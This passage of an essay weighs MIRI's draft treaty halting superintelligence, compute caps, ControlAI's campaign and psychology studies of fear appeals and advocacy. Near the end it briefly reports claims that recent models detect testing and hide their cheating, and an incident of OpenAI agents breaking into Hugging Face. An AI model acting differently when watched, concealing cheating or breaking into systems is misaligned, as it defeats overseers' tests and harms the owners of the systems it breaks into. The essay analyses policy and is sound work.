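These limits are low. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and two centuries to reach the 10^26 at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. Scher and colleagues describe 10^24 as slightly below the scale of models near the state of the art in August 2025, which understates how strict the limit is. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had passed 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit, by 2025.

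Under the treaty, people could keep using ChatGPT and other existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released many of these for anyone to download, so the drafters limit how much more they can be trained instead of trying to recall them.

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster above the limit, move it to a site that inspectors could visit and register it with a new international body. Inspectors would check that the chips were doing permitted work, and chips they couldn't check would stay switched off. A developer who wanted to train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list.

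Countries would also have to restrict research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on ways to train models outside monitored sites. Research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for particular jobs would remain legal. The United States and China would interview people who had worked on restricted topics and might track their employment. The drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

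The two countries would run the treaty together, each with a veto, and the rest of the world would join later. Countries that stayed out would get no AI chips. Members could respond to anyone who tried to build superintelligence with trade restrictions, visa bans, or a cyberattack or military strike on the facility. A country could use force only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives, and it would have to explain its actions publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the work stopped. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, which would give the others time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

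### Borders and delay

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that who should decide about a dangerous product depends on whom it harms. If it harms only willing customers, they can decide for themselves. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities or countries can each make their own rules. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, it needs a treaty. When politicians asked him about their proposed national halt to new data centres, he replied that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

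Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

This is a good argument for acting internationally, but it applies to asks of every size. It counts against a prohibition in one country as much as against SB 53, and governments could agree on incident reports, shared audits or licences without agreeing to stop anything.

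Yudkowsky argues that partial measures would not make people safer. Shutting down 5 per cent of AI research, he writes, would not save 5 per cent of the people AI would otherwise kill, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He contrasts this with climate change, where closing one coal plant leaves the world a little cooler.

Yudkowsky does not apply this strictly himself. In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he wrote that a six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium". Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though perhaps not by enough. The value of a delay depends on what people do with the extra time. Yudkowsky guessed in the same article that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more. If it takes exactly thirty, a thirty-year halt would be long enough and a five-year delay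 would be useless. But progress in safety research may depend more on chance. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that somebody finds a method that works, five extra years give a 14 per cent chance of success and thirty years give 60 per cent. The thirty-year halt is still much better, but the five-year one gives almost a quarter as much chance of success and may be far easier to get.

The argument also applies only to measures that stop some of the research and leave the rest unchanged. An audit might make every developer more careful without stopping any of them. Amodei thinks care can make the risk very small, and if he is right, audits are very useful. To dismiss them, Yudkowsky must also claim that nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence, however careful they are. He believes this, and most of his case for a treaty depends on it.

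MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares a worldwide halt with three other futures: light regulation like today's, one country controlling AI development, and countries sabotaging each other's projects. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but the halt. But cutting the chance of extinction from 20 per cent to 10 would be one of the best things any government had ever done, even though 10 per cent is still far too high. So someone who thinks only a treaty is good enough still has a reason to vote for an audit law that lowers the risk.

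### Unknown thresholds and better algorithms

Developers can't tell what a model will be able to do before they train it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they settle for limiting training FLOP because it can be measured in advance. They also want to stop before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards inspectors would have to control how people used the model as well as what they trained. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* likewise rejects a wait-and-see approach, on the grounds that nobody knows where the critical thresholds are.

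This kind of ignorance justifies a margin of safety but doesn't determine how wide it should be. Developers had trained at least 50 models above 10^24 FLOP by the time MIRI published its draft, and none had caused a catastrophe. A cap at the present frontier would account for the same uncertainty and sacrifice much less.

The drafters set the cap lower mainly because algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve in about four years what a run of 10^26 achieves now. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, so the low cap is a backup that allows for roughly four years of progress despite those restrictions. The backup is sensible if some research is likely to escape the restrictions, which seems certain.

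The case for restricting research uses the same figure. After a little over eight years of threefold improvement a year, sixteen H100s could do in a week what takes 10^26 FLOP today. Governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including those in people's homes, which the drafters think would be wrong even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

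In *Why a research ban?*, from the same online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. They expect that a ban on publishing new ones would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all companies. They would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies.

A cap on hardware needs a research ban only if it lasts a long time. If research progress is threefold each year, it amounts to a factor of 1.7 in six months, so the signatories of the 2023 pause letter had no need to restrict research. Over thirty years, no limit on hardware would work without a research ban. An advocate who wants a short pause can therefore leave out research restrictions, the part of the treaty that is hardest to defend. Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea".

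Part of the treaty's design may already be out of date. The drafters allowed people to run existing models freely because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors. If that is true, inspectors would need to monitor what people use the models for, which the drafters warned would be more invasive and might become impossible.

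### Nuclear and chemical precedents

Scher and colleagues find a precedent for almost everything in the draft treaty. A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty made the great powers scrap warships they had already built, much as the AI treaty would set its limit below the scale of existing models. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The draft's short-notice inspections follow the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its limits on research resemble American law, which since 1946 has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. The government dropped a 1979 case that might have settled whether that law is constitutional.

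The drafters say these examples show that governments can do such things, but don't show that a treaty on AI would work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still got the bomb. That is a respectable record for arms control, but the same record would be a failure for superintelligence if, as the drafters believe, a single one built anywhere would be as dangerous as a nuclear war.

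Most of the precedents also restrict less than the proposed treaty would. The test ban and the naval treaty only set limits, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons. In *Can a technology really be stopped?* Yudkowsky and Soares also cite new drugs, nuclear power and hairstyling, all of which need a licence in the United States, though they think Americans regulate most of these things far too much. The closest matches to a prohibition are the bans on chemical weapons and blinding lasers, but armies could manage without either. Governments would find it much harder to give up a machine that seemed likely to win every war and cure most diseases. They also negotiated the nuclear treaties after seeing what the bomb did to Hiroshima, while MIRI is asking them to act before anything comparable has happened.

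The precedents do help with one common objection, that rivals who distrust each other will never let inspectors in. Under START I, the 1991 arms treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share nearly all the data their missiles sent back during test flights.

### ControlAI's plan to win a prohibition

MIRI drafted a treaty for governments that already want one, and ControlAI is trying to persuade governments to want one. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that the main obstacle is ignorance. Most of the lawmakers they have briefed had never heard anyone explain the danger of extinction, and one frank conversation was often enough to win them over. They also found that politicians take little notice of an expert who once signed a statement, because a single signature from someone who expects human extinction "sounds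 weak and almost fake". ControlAI's answer to this charge of insincerity is that every worried expert should say so loudly and repeatedly.

ControlAI talks only about extinction because it expects officials negotiating a prohibition to be tempted by half-measures at every stage, since their countries would be giving up economic and military advantages. Miotti and colleagues think officials will resist that temptation only if they believe humanity will not survive unless nobody builds superintelligence. They expect people who vaguely dislike AI to settle for less. When ControlAI counts lawmakers' public remarks, it includes only those that mention extinction or preventing superintelligence, and it regards any time its staff spend promoting worries about jobs as a failure.

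Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same conclusion in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, partly because they doubt there are enough years left to start with people's concerns about deepfakes and lead them gradually to superintelligence. They also point out that the remedies for the two problems hardly overlap, so a government that dealt perfectly with deepfakes would have done almost nothing to prevent extinction.

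Miotti and colleagues expect little organised opposition because almost nobody wants to die, so they hope to succeed with a fraction of the money spent on campaigns over abortion. This is the least convincing part of their plan. Plenty of people deny that superintelligence would cause extinction, and the companies that would lose their business under a ban have strong reasons to deny it too. Leading the Future already has more than $100 million to spend against rules far milder than a ban.

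They estimate that $50 million a year would give them about a 10 per cent chance of winning a prohibition, and $500 million about 30 per cent. They admit that these figures come "mostly by gut feeling", and list six things that have to go right. These include keeping the organisation sound while it grows very fast, making superintelligence one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and two or three other countries, and getting a ban that the major powers enforce. If all six are equally likely, an overall chance of 10 per cent requires about a 68 per cent chance of each. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the overall chance falls to about 1.6 per cent, still above the 1.2 per cent at which a treaty became the better ask in the earlier invented example.

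China is the hardest of these problems. ControlAI concentrates on the G7, a group of rich democracies, because it thinks it can influence democratic governments, so its plan has no direct way to persuade Beijing. ControlAI hopes that China will decide a ban is in its own interest, or that the coalition will be powerful enough to deter China.

ControlAI does not support every drastic proposal. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes a ban on data centres in the United States alone, because the country would give up scientific and military power while others carried on.

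ControlAI also asks most lawmakers for less than it wants. More than a hundred British lawmakers have signed its statement, which mentions the risk of extinction, says that superintelligence would compromise national security, and asks the government to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A licence requirement or even an audit rule would satisfy that request. ControlAI is open about wanting a prohibition, so this is an honest second choice of the kind Christiano described. But a signature is evidence that a lawmaker wants regulation, and only weak evidence of whether they would vote for a ban.

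### The TIME article and the airstrike

Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter of March 2023 because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. His TIME article, published a week after the letter's date, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to track every AI chip sold and to set a cap on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement started building a large cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

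Business Insider called *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* "alarming", and a reporter raised it at a White House press briefing. Some of the most worried reactions came from people who shared Yudkowsky's fear. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader expected the article to "just alienate people" and lose safety researchers the credibility they had built up. Another feared that if a few years passed without a disaster, nobody would listen to the next alarm. A third tried it on four friends who had nothing to do with AI. One thought drastically slowing AI development made sense, while another agreed that AI needed safeguards but found the article overwrought. Friends are a poor sample, but the second answer suggests that a reader can dislike the tone and still accept the warning.

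Yudkowsky complains that opponents turned his sentence into a call for "bombing datacenters", words he never wrote, and in some versions for nuclear strikes. He had described governments using conventional weapons to defend an international ban that was otherwise working. The misquotation suggests a man attacking one datacenter with a truck bomb while all the others keep running, which Yudkowsky considers both wrong and useless. He is right about this, and the people who invented the quotation owed him a correction.

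An accurate reading of Yudkowsky's article isn't reassuring either. He wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. Forum members who had read him carefully still objected. One pointed out that his proposal allowed strikes on countries that had never signed a treaty, which goes beyond enforcing one. Another replied that a country openly making biological weapons could expect the same treatment whether or not it had signed the convention against them. Others recalled that Israel destroyed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007 without starting a war. Somebody pointed out in response that in both cases a nuclear power was attacking a country without nuclear weapons.

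He gives three reasons for spelling out the use of force. First, some treaties have no real enforcement, and this one would need it. Second, if he had left it out, critics would have called him too naive to realise that the treaty might have to be enforced. Third, countries start wars by misjudging what others will fight over. He cites the view that Hitler read Britain's politely worded warnings about Poland as a sign of weakness, and a similar misunderstanding before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

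The last reason is a good one for diplomats, but governments don't learn each other's red lines from magazine articles. The second is stronger for an advocate. Force is part of what he is asking for, so asking for the treaty without mentioning the airstrikes would mislead people in the way Leahy and Alfour condemned. The main text of MIRI's draft is more evasive than the TIME article. It refers to countries escalating to "other means at their disposal", and readers have to turn to the articles at the back, or to MIRI's summary, to learn that this includes military action.

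Readers also disagreed over how likely extinction must be to justify such a policy. One forum member found Yudkowsky's proposals consistent for someone 99 per cent sure of disaster, but "absolutely insane" for anyone who puts the risk below 20 per cent. In another discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, on LessWrong, a commenter called the proposals deranged if the risk is 1 per cent and reasonable if it is above 50 per cent. Another commenter replied that 1 per cent of eight billion people is 80 million.

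Invented figures can illustrate the disagreement. If enforcing a treaty added one percentage point to the chance of a nuclear war that killed two billion people, it would kill 20 million people on average. Cutting the chance of extinction by one point would save 80 million. If enforcement added ten points to the chance of war, the treaty would have to cut the chance of extinction by at least 2.5 points to save as many lives as it took. Someone who thinks the whole risk is 1 per cent would consider that impossible. No single percentage separates sane from insane, because the answer depends on both the risk of extinction and how far the treaty would raise the danger of war.

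### What MIRI concedes

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they aren't policy experts and that their draft may contain foolish mistakes. They also accept that legislation that is easier to pass but less directly useful could be a step toward something more ambitious, though they write more about the ambitious kind.

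MIRI suggests that the United States and China work toward a treaty in stages. They would begin by promising not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and by tracking AI chips within their own borders. Their officials would then set up secure channels, exchange information about their most capable systems and warn each other before major training runs. After that, the two countries would negotiate limits, test ways of verifying them and write a treaty that others could join.

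The first two stages of MIRI's plan are mostly disclosure, the smallest measure on the scale, so people asking for the largest measure and people asking for the smallest could work together for some time. But MIRI also says where the stages lead, so nobody who had read its plan could mistake the early steps for a solution, as Soares feared people would with SB 1047.

Taking the treaty in stages makes it easier to reach but uses up time that the drafters don't think we have, a drawback they partly acknowledge. The negotiations for START I took nine years, on and off. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year for nine years, a training run of any given size would become nearly 20,000 times as effective, and 10^24 FLOP would no longer be a cautious limit. The drafters think their proposal would be sufficient if governments adopted it today, but less reliable the longer they wait.

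MIRI responds to the charge that it is asking for the impossible by arguing that political will often appears suddenly. A near miss or a surge of public feeling could change what governments will accept, and they would then want a text to work from. This is a decent reason to write a treaty but a weaker reason to ask for nothing else in the meantime, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't go that far. They regard emergency shutdown mechanisms in AI chips, for example, as a cheap step that could help slightly.

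### Objections to a treaty

Cheating is the most practical worry. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledged that dangerous AI work is hard to tell from harmless work. To separate them, the draft relies on the fact that training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so inspectors could slow the connections and leave the chips usable. However, current technology for monitoring chips remotely probably has security holes, so inspectors would have to be physically present.

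The low cap makes their job harder. Running at full speed, about 390 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in a month. At the draft's prices, that hardware would cost $12 million, which a rich criminal or a small state could afford. A run of 10^26 FLOP in six months would need about 6,500 chips, costing about $200 million. A cap of 10^26 would be easier to police, though a breach of the lower cap would probably be much less dangerous.

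New chips would be easier to track because Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Governments would have to find the chips already sold, using electricity records, informers and spies. The treaty is weakest at military and intelligence sites, where governments could get lighter inspections with fewer foreign visitors and where a secret state project would be likely to hide. As drafted, the United States and China must both agree to any short-notice inspection, so either could apparently block one of itself. Each would then depend on its own spies to watch the other, as both do now.

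Critics also fear that a treaty would give governments too much power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* that states already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more prohibition is "a drop in the bucket". The treaty would bind governments too, so no state could build superintelligence for itself. Scher and colleagues add that without a treaty, one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history.

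These are fair replies to someone content with the present course, but they are weaker against a supporter of licences or audits, who also wants to restrain the companies and wouldn't need to monitor researchers' jobs. The treaty would also leave two governments deciding what everyone else may train, and a country that disagreed would lose its supply of chips. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the burden on ordinary people to be small if governments act soon, and much greater in ten years if AI development by then needs only a laptop. They don't think such a regime can last forever and want humanity to use the time to find another way out, but the intrusion will grow if nobody finds one.

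Others think a halt would leave the world worse off. A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that slowing AI would delay useful inventions for no reason and "lobotomize" the best tool for dealing with falling birth rates and weak productivity. Another reader answered that even without superintelligence, ordinary competition could produce bad outcomes such as extreme concentrations of power. MIRI's draft leaves room for medical AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares recommend letting biochemists and builders of nuclear plants move faster to make up for lost progress. They also argue that superintelligence has no benefits if it kills everyone, which is true, but the critic doubts that it would. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent would be giving up a 95 per cent chance of those benefits for as long as the halt lasted, and Bostrom's count of the people who would die waiting applies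 in full.

The remaining objection is that nobody knows enough to justify giving up so much. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, doubts that AI is heading towards human extinction but thinks the proposals in Yudkowsky and Soares's book deserve serious consideration. Dean Ball, arguing against a ban in Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, suspected that no major company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the US government. This assumes that the company would notice, but Yudkowsky points out that recent models can usually tell when they are being tested and sometimes hide their cheating. A model could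 also do harm before its release.

The comparison with nuclear power supports a somewhat different policy from the one the drafters base on it. Regulators permit a reactor only if its operator can show that it is safe. The same rule for AI would be a licence, the third step on the scale. But if Scher and colleagues are right that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, no developer could meet the standard, and wherever the licence applied, it would stop superintelligence as completely as a ban. An advocate who found "prohibition" too extreme a word could ask for that licence, but this would be honest only if he also said that he expected every application to fail.

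## Experiments on how a proposed remedy changes belief in a warning

Soares believes that listeners trust an extinction claim less when the speaker asks for little. Forum readers who disliked Yudkowsky's TIME article feared that asking for a great deal would have the same effect. Experiments can test both predictions. Psychologists have run many experiments on related questions, but most concern climate change or health. The results may not carry over to superintelligence, because many people first heard of it in the last few years, whereas they have heard climate and health warnings for decades and know roughly what the remedies are.

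### Doubting a problem because of its solution

Campbell and Kay (2014) argue in *Solution Aversion* that people often doubt a problem because they dislike the solution. Three of their four studies concerned climate change. These combined surveys with experiments, and suggested that Republicans doubt environmental science partly because the best-known remedies conflict with their values. In the fourth study, which was about crime, it was supporters of gun control who doubted a problem when they disliked its solution.

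Campbell attributed the divide to a general habit of denying facts that threaten one's ideology, "left, right or center" (Duke Today, 2014). The researchers also said that larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture.

This is decent support for the worry about sounding extreme, since a worldwide ban enforced by inspectors offends many people's values. Soares cited Cruz and Vance as listeners put off by advocates who seemed fishy, but they may have discounted the danger because they already disliked regulation. In that case, speaking more frankly would not have helped.

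But the doubt comes from disliking a remedy, and people don't always dislike large remedies more than small ones. Sacks objected to state disclosure laws, which are about the smallest possible ask. In July and August 2026, Engagious, a company that tests political messages, ran focus groups on AI in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to show their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but were more receptive to specific measures. Some of the conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement, the largest ask, which answered their objection to the smaller ones.

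### Frightening people with and without a way out

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, then both at Berkeley, studied a different reason for doubting bad news. Many people believe that the world is basically just, meaning that people mostly get what they deserve. A forecast of undeserved disaster contradicts this belief, and people can protect the belief by doubting the forecast.

Feinberg and Willer's first experiment, published in 2011, asked 97 Berkeley undergraduates how just they thought the world was. The students then read a text about global warming that was either dire or hopeful about solutions. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, in which 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences. Half of them were given sentences like "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others were given sentences that said the opposite.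 They all then answered questions about climate change. Feinberg and Willer concluded that dire messages make people who believe in a just world more sceptical. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, Willer advised scientists to be less apocalyptic and to offer solutions, and thought most people could then get past their doubts.

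These samples are very small. With about 22 people in each half, the second experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) or more, which would be a huge effect for unscrambling a few sentences. Small experiments that find an effect also tend to exaggerate it, so it is better to treat the result as a possibility than as a general rule about persuasion.

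If this finding holds, it counts against giving a warning with no remedy, as the 2023 extinction statement did, but not against asking for a treaty, which is at least a remedy. Together with Campbell and Kay's result, it implies that an advocate should offer a remedy, preferably one the audience will tolerate.

Health researchers have studied this question for much longer. They use the term *fear appeal* for a message that threatens people with harm unless they do as it recommends, such as giving up smoking. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a dispute among specialists. Opponents say that fear makes people defensive and that such messages work only in very rare cases, while supporters say that they improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour. In 2015, Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled the results of many experiments and found that fear appeals generally work, and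 work better when they also tell people what they can do.

*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, in which fear appeals mostly improved people's attitudes and their stated intention to get vaccinated. Only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a frightening message and found no difference in how many people did.

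A common explanation of the mixed results is the extended parallel process model, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes. A frightened person can try to control the danger by taking the recommended action, or control the fear by resisting the message. People try to control the danger when they think the action would work and that they can do it.

Warnings about AI do poorly on both counts. A listener can get vaccinated in an afternoon but can't stop superintelligence by changing a habit. Advocates can at most ask listeners to write to a politician in support of a law or a treaty. A disclosure law looks achievable but unlikely to save everyone's life, while a treaty might save everyone but looks out of reach. On this model, either ask could lead listeners to deal with the fear by dismissing the warning, and Soares and his critics would each be right about half of the problem.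 Nobody has tested this for AI. The model does suggest that people who want a treaty should spend more of their time explaining how governments could get one, as ControlAI does with its six steps.

Fear may also not lead to action. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a review of research on road safety messages, quotes psychologists who say that the onset of fear does not by itself predict whether people will sell their shares or start running. This is a further reason to doubt Tyler Cowen's test of sincerity, which assumes that frightened people bet against the market.

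### Small measures that displace large ones

Soares complained that SB 1047 encouraged people to think annual reports could more or less deal with the problem. In 2019, three American researchers published six experiments, mostly on climate policy, that tested something similar. Their small measure was a *nudge*, a change in the default that leaves people free to choose otherwise. Households would get renewable electricity unless they opted out. Their large measure was a $40 tax on each ton of carbon.

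Some participants could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, everyone considered both measures, but some decided about the tax before hearing of the nudge. The researchers also tested a pair of pension policies, with default enrollment in a savings plan as the nudge and a higher social security tax as the large measure.

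| Participants | Large measure | Small measure | Support for the large measure on its own | Support with the small measure alongside or first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Carbon tax | Energy nudge | 70% | 55% |
| 401 | Carbon tax | Energy nudge | 72% | 63% |
| 399, reminded that the tax raises living costs | Carbon tax | Energy nudge | 46% | 38% |
| About 400, with the same reminder | Carbon tax | Energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
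| About 400, with the same reminder | Carbon tax | Pension nudge | 44% | 44% |
| 409 | Carbon tax | Energy nudge | 61% | 43% |
| 401 | Social security tax | Pension nudge | 59% | 41% |
| 321 former students of public policy | Carbon tax | Energy nudge | 76% | 59% |
| 320 former students of public policy | Social security tax | Pension nudge | 64% | 54% |

A few of these drops are small enough to be chance, but the average effect across the climate experiments was about 0.3 standard deviations. In the fifth row, a nudge about pensions did not reduce support for the carbon tax, which rules out the explanation that people dislike approving two policies at once. Over half of the former policy students had held jobs in which they influenced policy, so experience did not prevent the drop.

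People seem to have overrated the nudge. In the first experiment they judged it about as effective as the tax, which would cut emissions far more. The researchers ran a final experiment to see whether correcting this would raise support for the tax. Support for the tax was 70 per cent among people who considered it first and 60 per cent among those who considered the nudge first. It was 72 per cent among people who considered the nudge first but were told that it would have little effect on emissions. Support for the nudge stayed at around 80 per cent either way.

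That is good news for advocates who ask for a modest measure and say that it is modest, as Christiano did. An advocate who tells a committee that incident reports are worth having but won't prevent extinction may protect the case for a larger measure without losing the reports. The experiments also give some reason to doubt that talk of a treaty will frighten people away from a modest law. About 86 per cent of participants supported the energy nudge, whether they considered the tax before, after or alongside it. On this evidence, it is safer to mention the large measure first.

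These results call for caution because the participants made hypothetical choices, without lobbyists trying to influence them. Voters pay a carbon tax directly, while the costs of an AI treaty would be harder for them to see, so they might be less eager for an excuse to avoid one. The experiments also measured support for policies, not belief in climate change. They support Soares's claim that a small measure can give false reassurance, but they can't show that asking for one makes a speaker look insincere, because none of them included a speaker.

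### Trust in the person giving the warning

Attari, Krantz and Weber did study a speaker in 2016, again on climate change. They told survey respondents about the carbon footprint of a researcher who was advising people to save energy. Respondents found a researcher with a large footprint less credible and were less inclined to follow the advice, even though the researcher's footprint doesn't affect whether saving energy is a good idea.

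The closest equivalent in AI is someone who warns of extinction while building more capable models. The result therefore gives some support to the charge that the heads of AI companies are insincere. It is much less relevant to a state senator or a campaigner who asks for a modest law, since neither is doing what they warn against. Listeners may judge asking for too little differently from failing to follow your own advice.

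Engagious tested the executives' warnings in its July focus groups, using a script that argued people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had said so. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the August round, Engagious replaced their warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and dangers that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed plausible. Several participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

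Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives no figures. The company also changed other parts of the script, and the August version included an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction, so the break-in may not explain the whole effect. It is also unclear whether the conservatives thought the executives were lying or just wrong. Still, an actual incident seems to persuade people who don't trust the person describing the danger. If so, the executives' sincerity matters less than it did in 2023, when there was little evidence besides their word.

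Participants supported all six policies presented in July, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The second script's list included government testing, incident reports, a "kill switch" for emergencies and tighter controls on chip exports. Advocates who want only measures of that kind may not need to mention extinction, and mentioning it could look like a tactic, which is what Sacks alleged. But arguing for a ban on superintelligence requires mentioning extinction, because no lesser danger would justify a ban. The focus groups did not test a ban.

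### A radical group beside a moderate one

The advocates asking for a treaty and those asking for disclosure are often different people, and the public may judge one group by the other. A radical group could make the moderates look reasonable or make the whole movement look unreasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested these possibilities with 2,772 people in two online experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change.

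Participants first read about one invented group, then about a second, moderate one whose description never changed. The researchers varied whether the first group's agenda and tactics were moderate or radical. In the climate experiment, the moderate agenda was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and the radical one was to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Moderate tactics were peaceful marches, and radical tactics were damaging property and throwing stones at company employees' cars.

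Radical tactics slightly increased support for the moderate group. Average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69 to 73 in the second, which used a longer scale. The increase was about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, and the second had preregistered hypotheses. The moderates looked less radical by comparison, and participants identified with them more.

A radical agenda made no difference to support for the moderate group in either experiment, but it greatly reduced support for the group that held it. In the animal rights experiment, calling for an end to all use of animals cut support for that group from 4.46 to 2.53. Dousing streets in blood and sometimes advocating violence cut it less, from 3.94 to 2.99.

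Groups that ask for a treaty have a radical agenda but usually ordinary tactics. The experiments suggest that such a group should expect to be less popular than one asking for disclosure, as people who worry about sounding extreme would predict. They also suggest that such a group does little harm to groups asking for less, but doesn't help them either. The experiments don't support some advocates' hope that demanding a ban will make licences look moderate.

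Simpson and colleagues point out that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes them more likely to contrast the groups than if months had passed in between. In real politics, opponents will also try to persuade people that the two groups are the same. The experiments don't cover a single speaker who wants a treaty but asks for a disclosure law, since listeners would have no second speaker to compare him with.

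The distinction between agendas and tactics may explain why Yudkowsky minded the misquotation of his TIME article so much. The misquotation presented an agenda for governments as a tactic for activists, and people dislike groups that use violence.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that bystanders give agendas less weight than tactics because activists write agendas to make a good impression, while tactics are things that have actually happened. If the public discounts agendas in this way, asking for a treaty is weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be to an ideal listener. In the earlier invented example, a large ask raised a listener's confidence in the speaker from 50 to 80 per cent, but it would barely change the confidence of someone who regards all asks as public relations.

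### Warnings about AI with no ask attached

The largest experiments on extinction claims about AI tested the warning by itself. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

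The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, which could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. So a few headlines move opinion slightly in the direction the people giving the warning intend.

The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes, as critics like Dylan Baker's colleagues have long complained. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group thought present harms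 more likely than catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes this as evidence that extinction talk does not distract individuals, but notes that it leaves open whether such talk diverts research money and regulators' attention.

Smaller studies point the same way but deserve less weight. In *what happens if you present 500 people with an argument that*, people read arguments that AI is dangerous, and their opinions moved only slightly towards that view. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But participants reported their own change of mind immediately after reading material designed to persuade them, when most people know what answer is expected.

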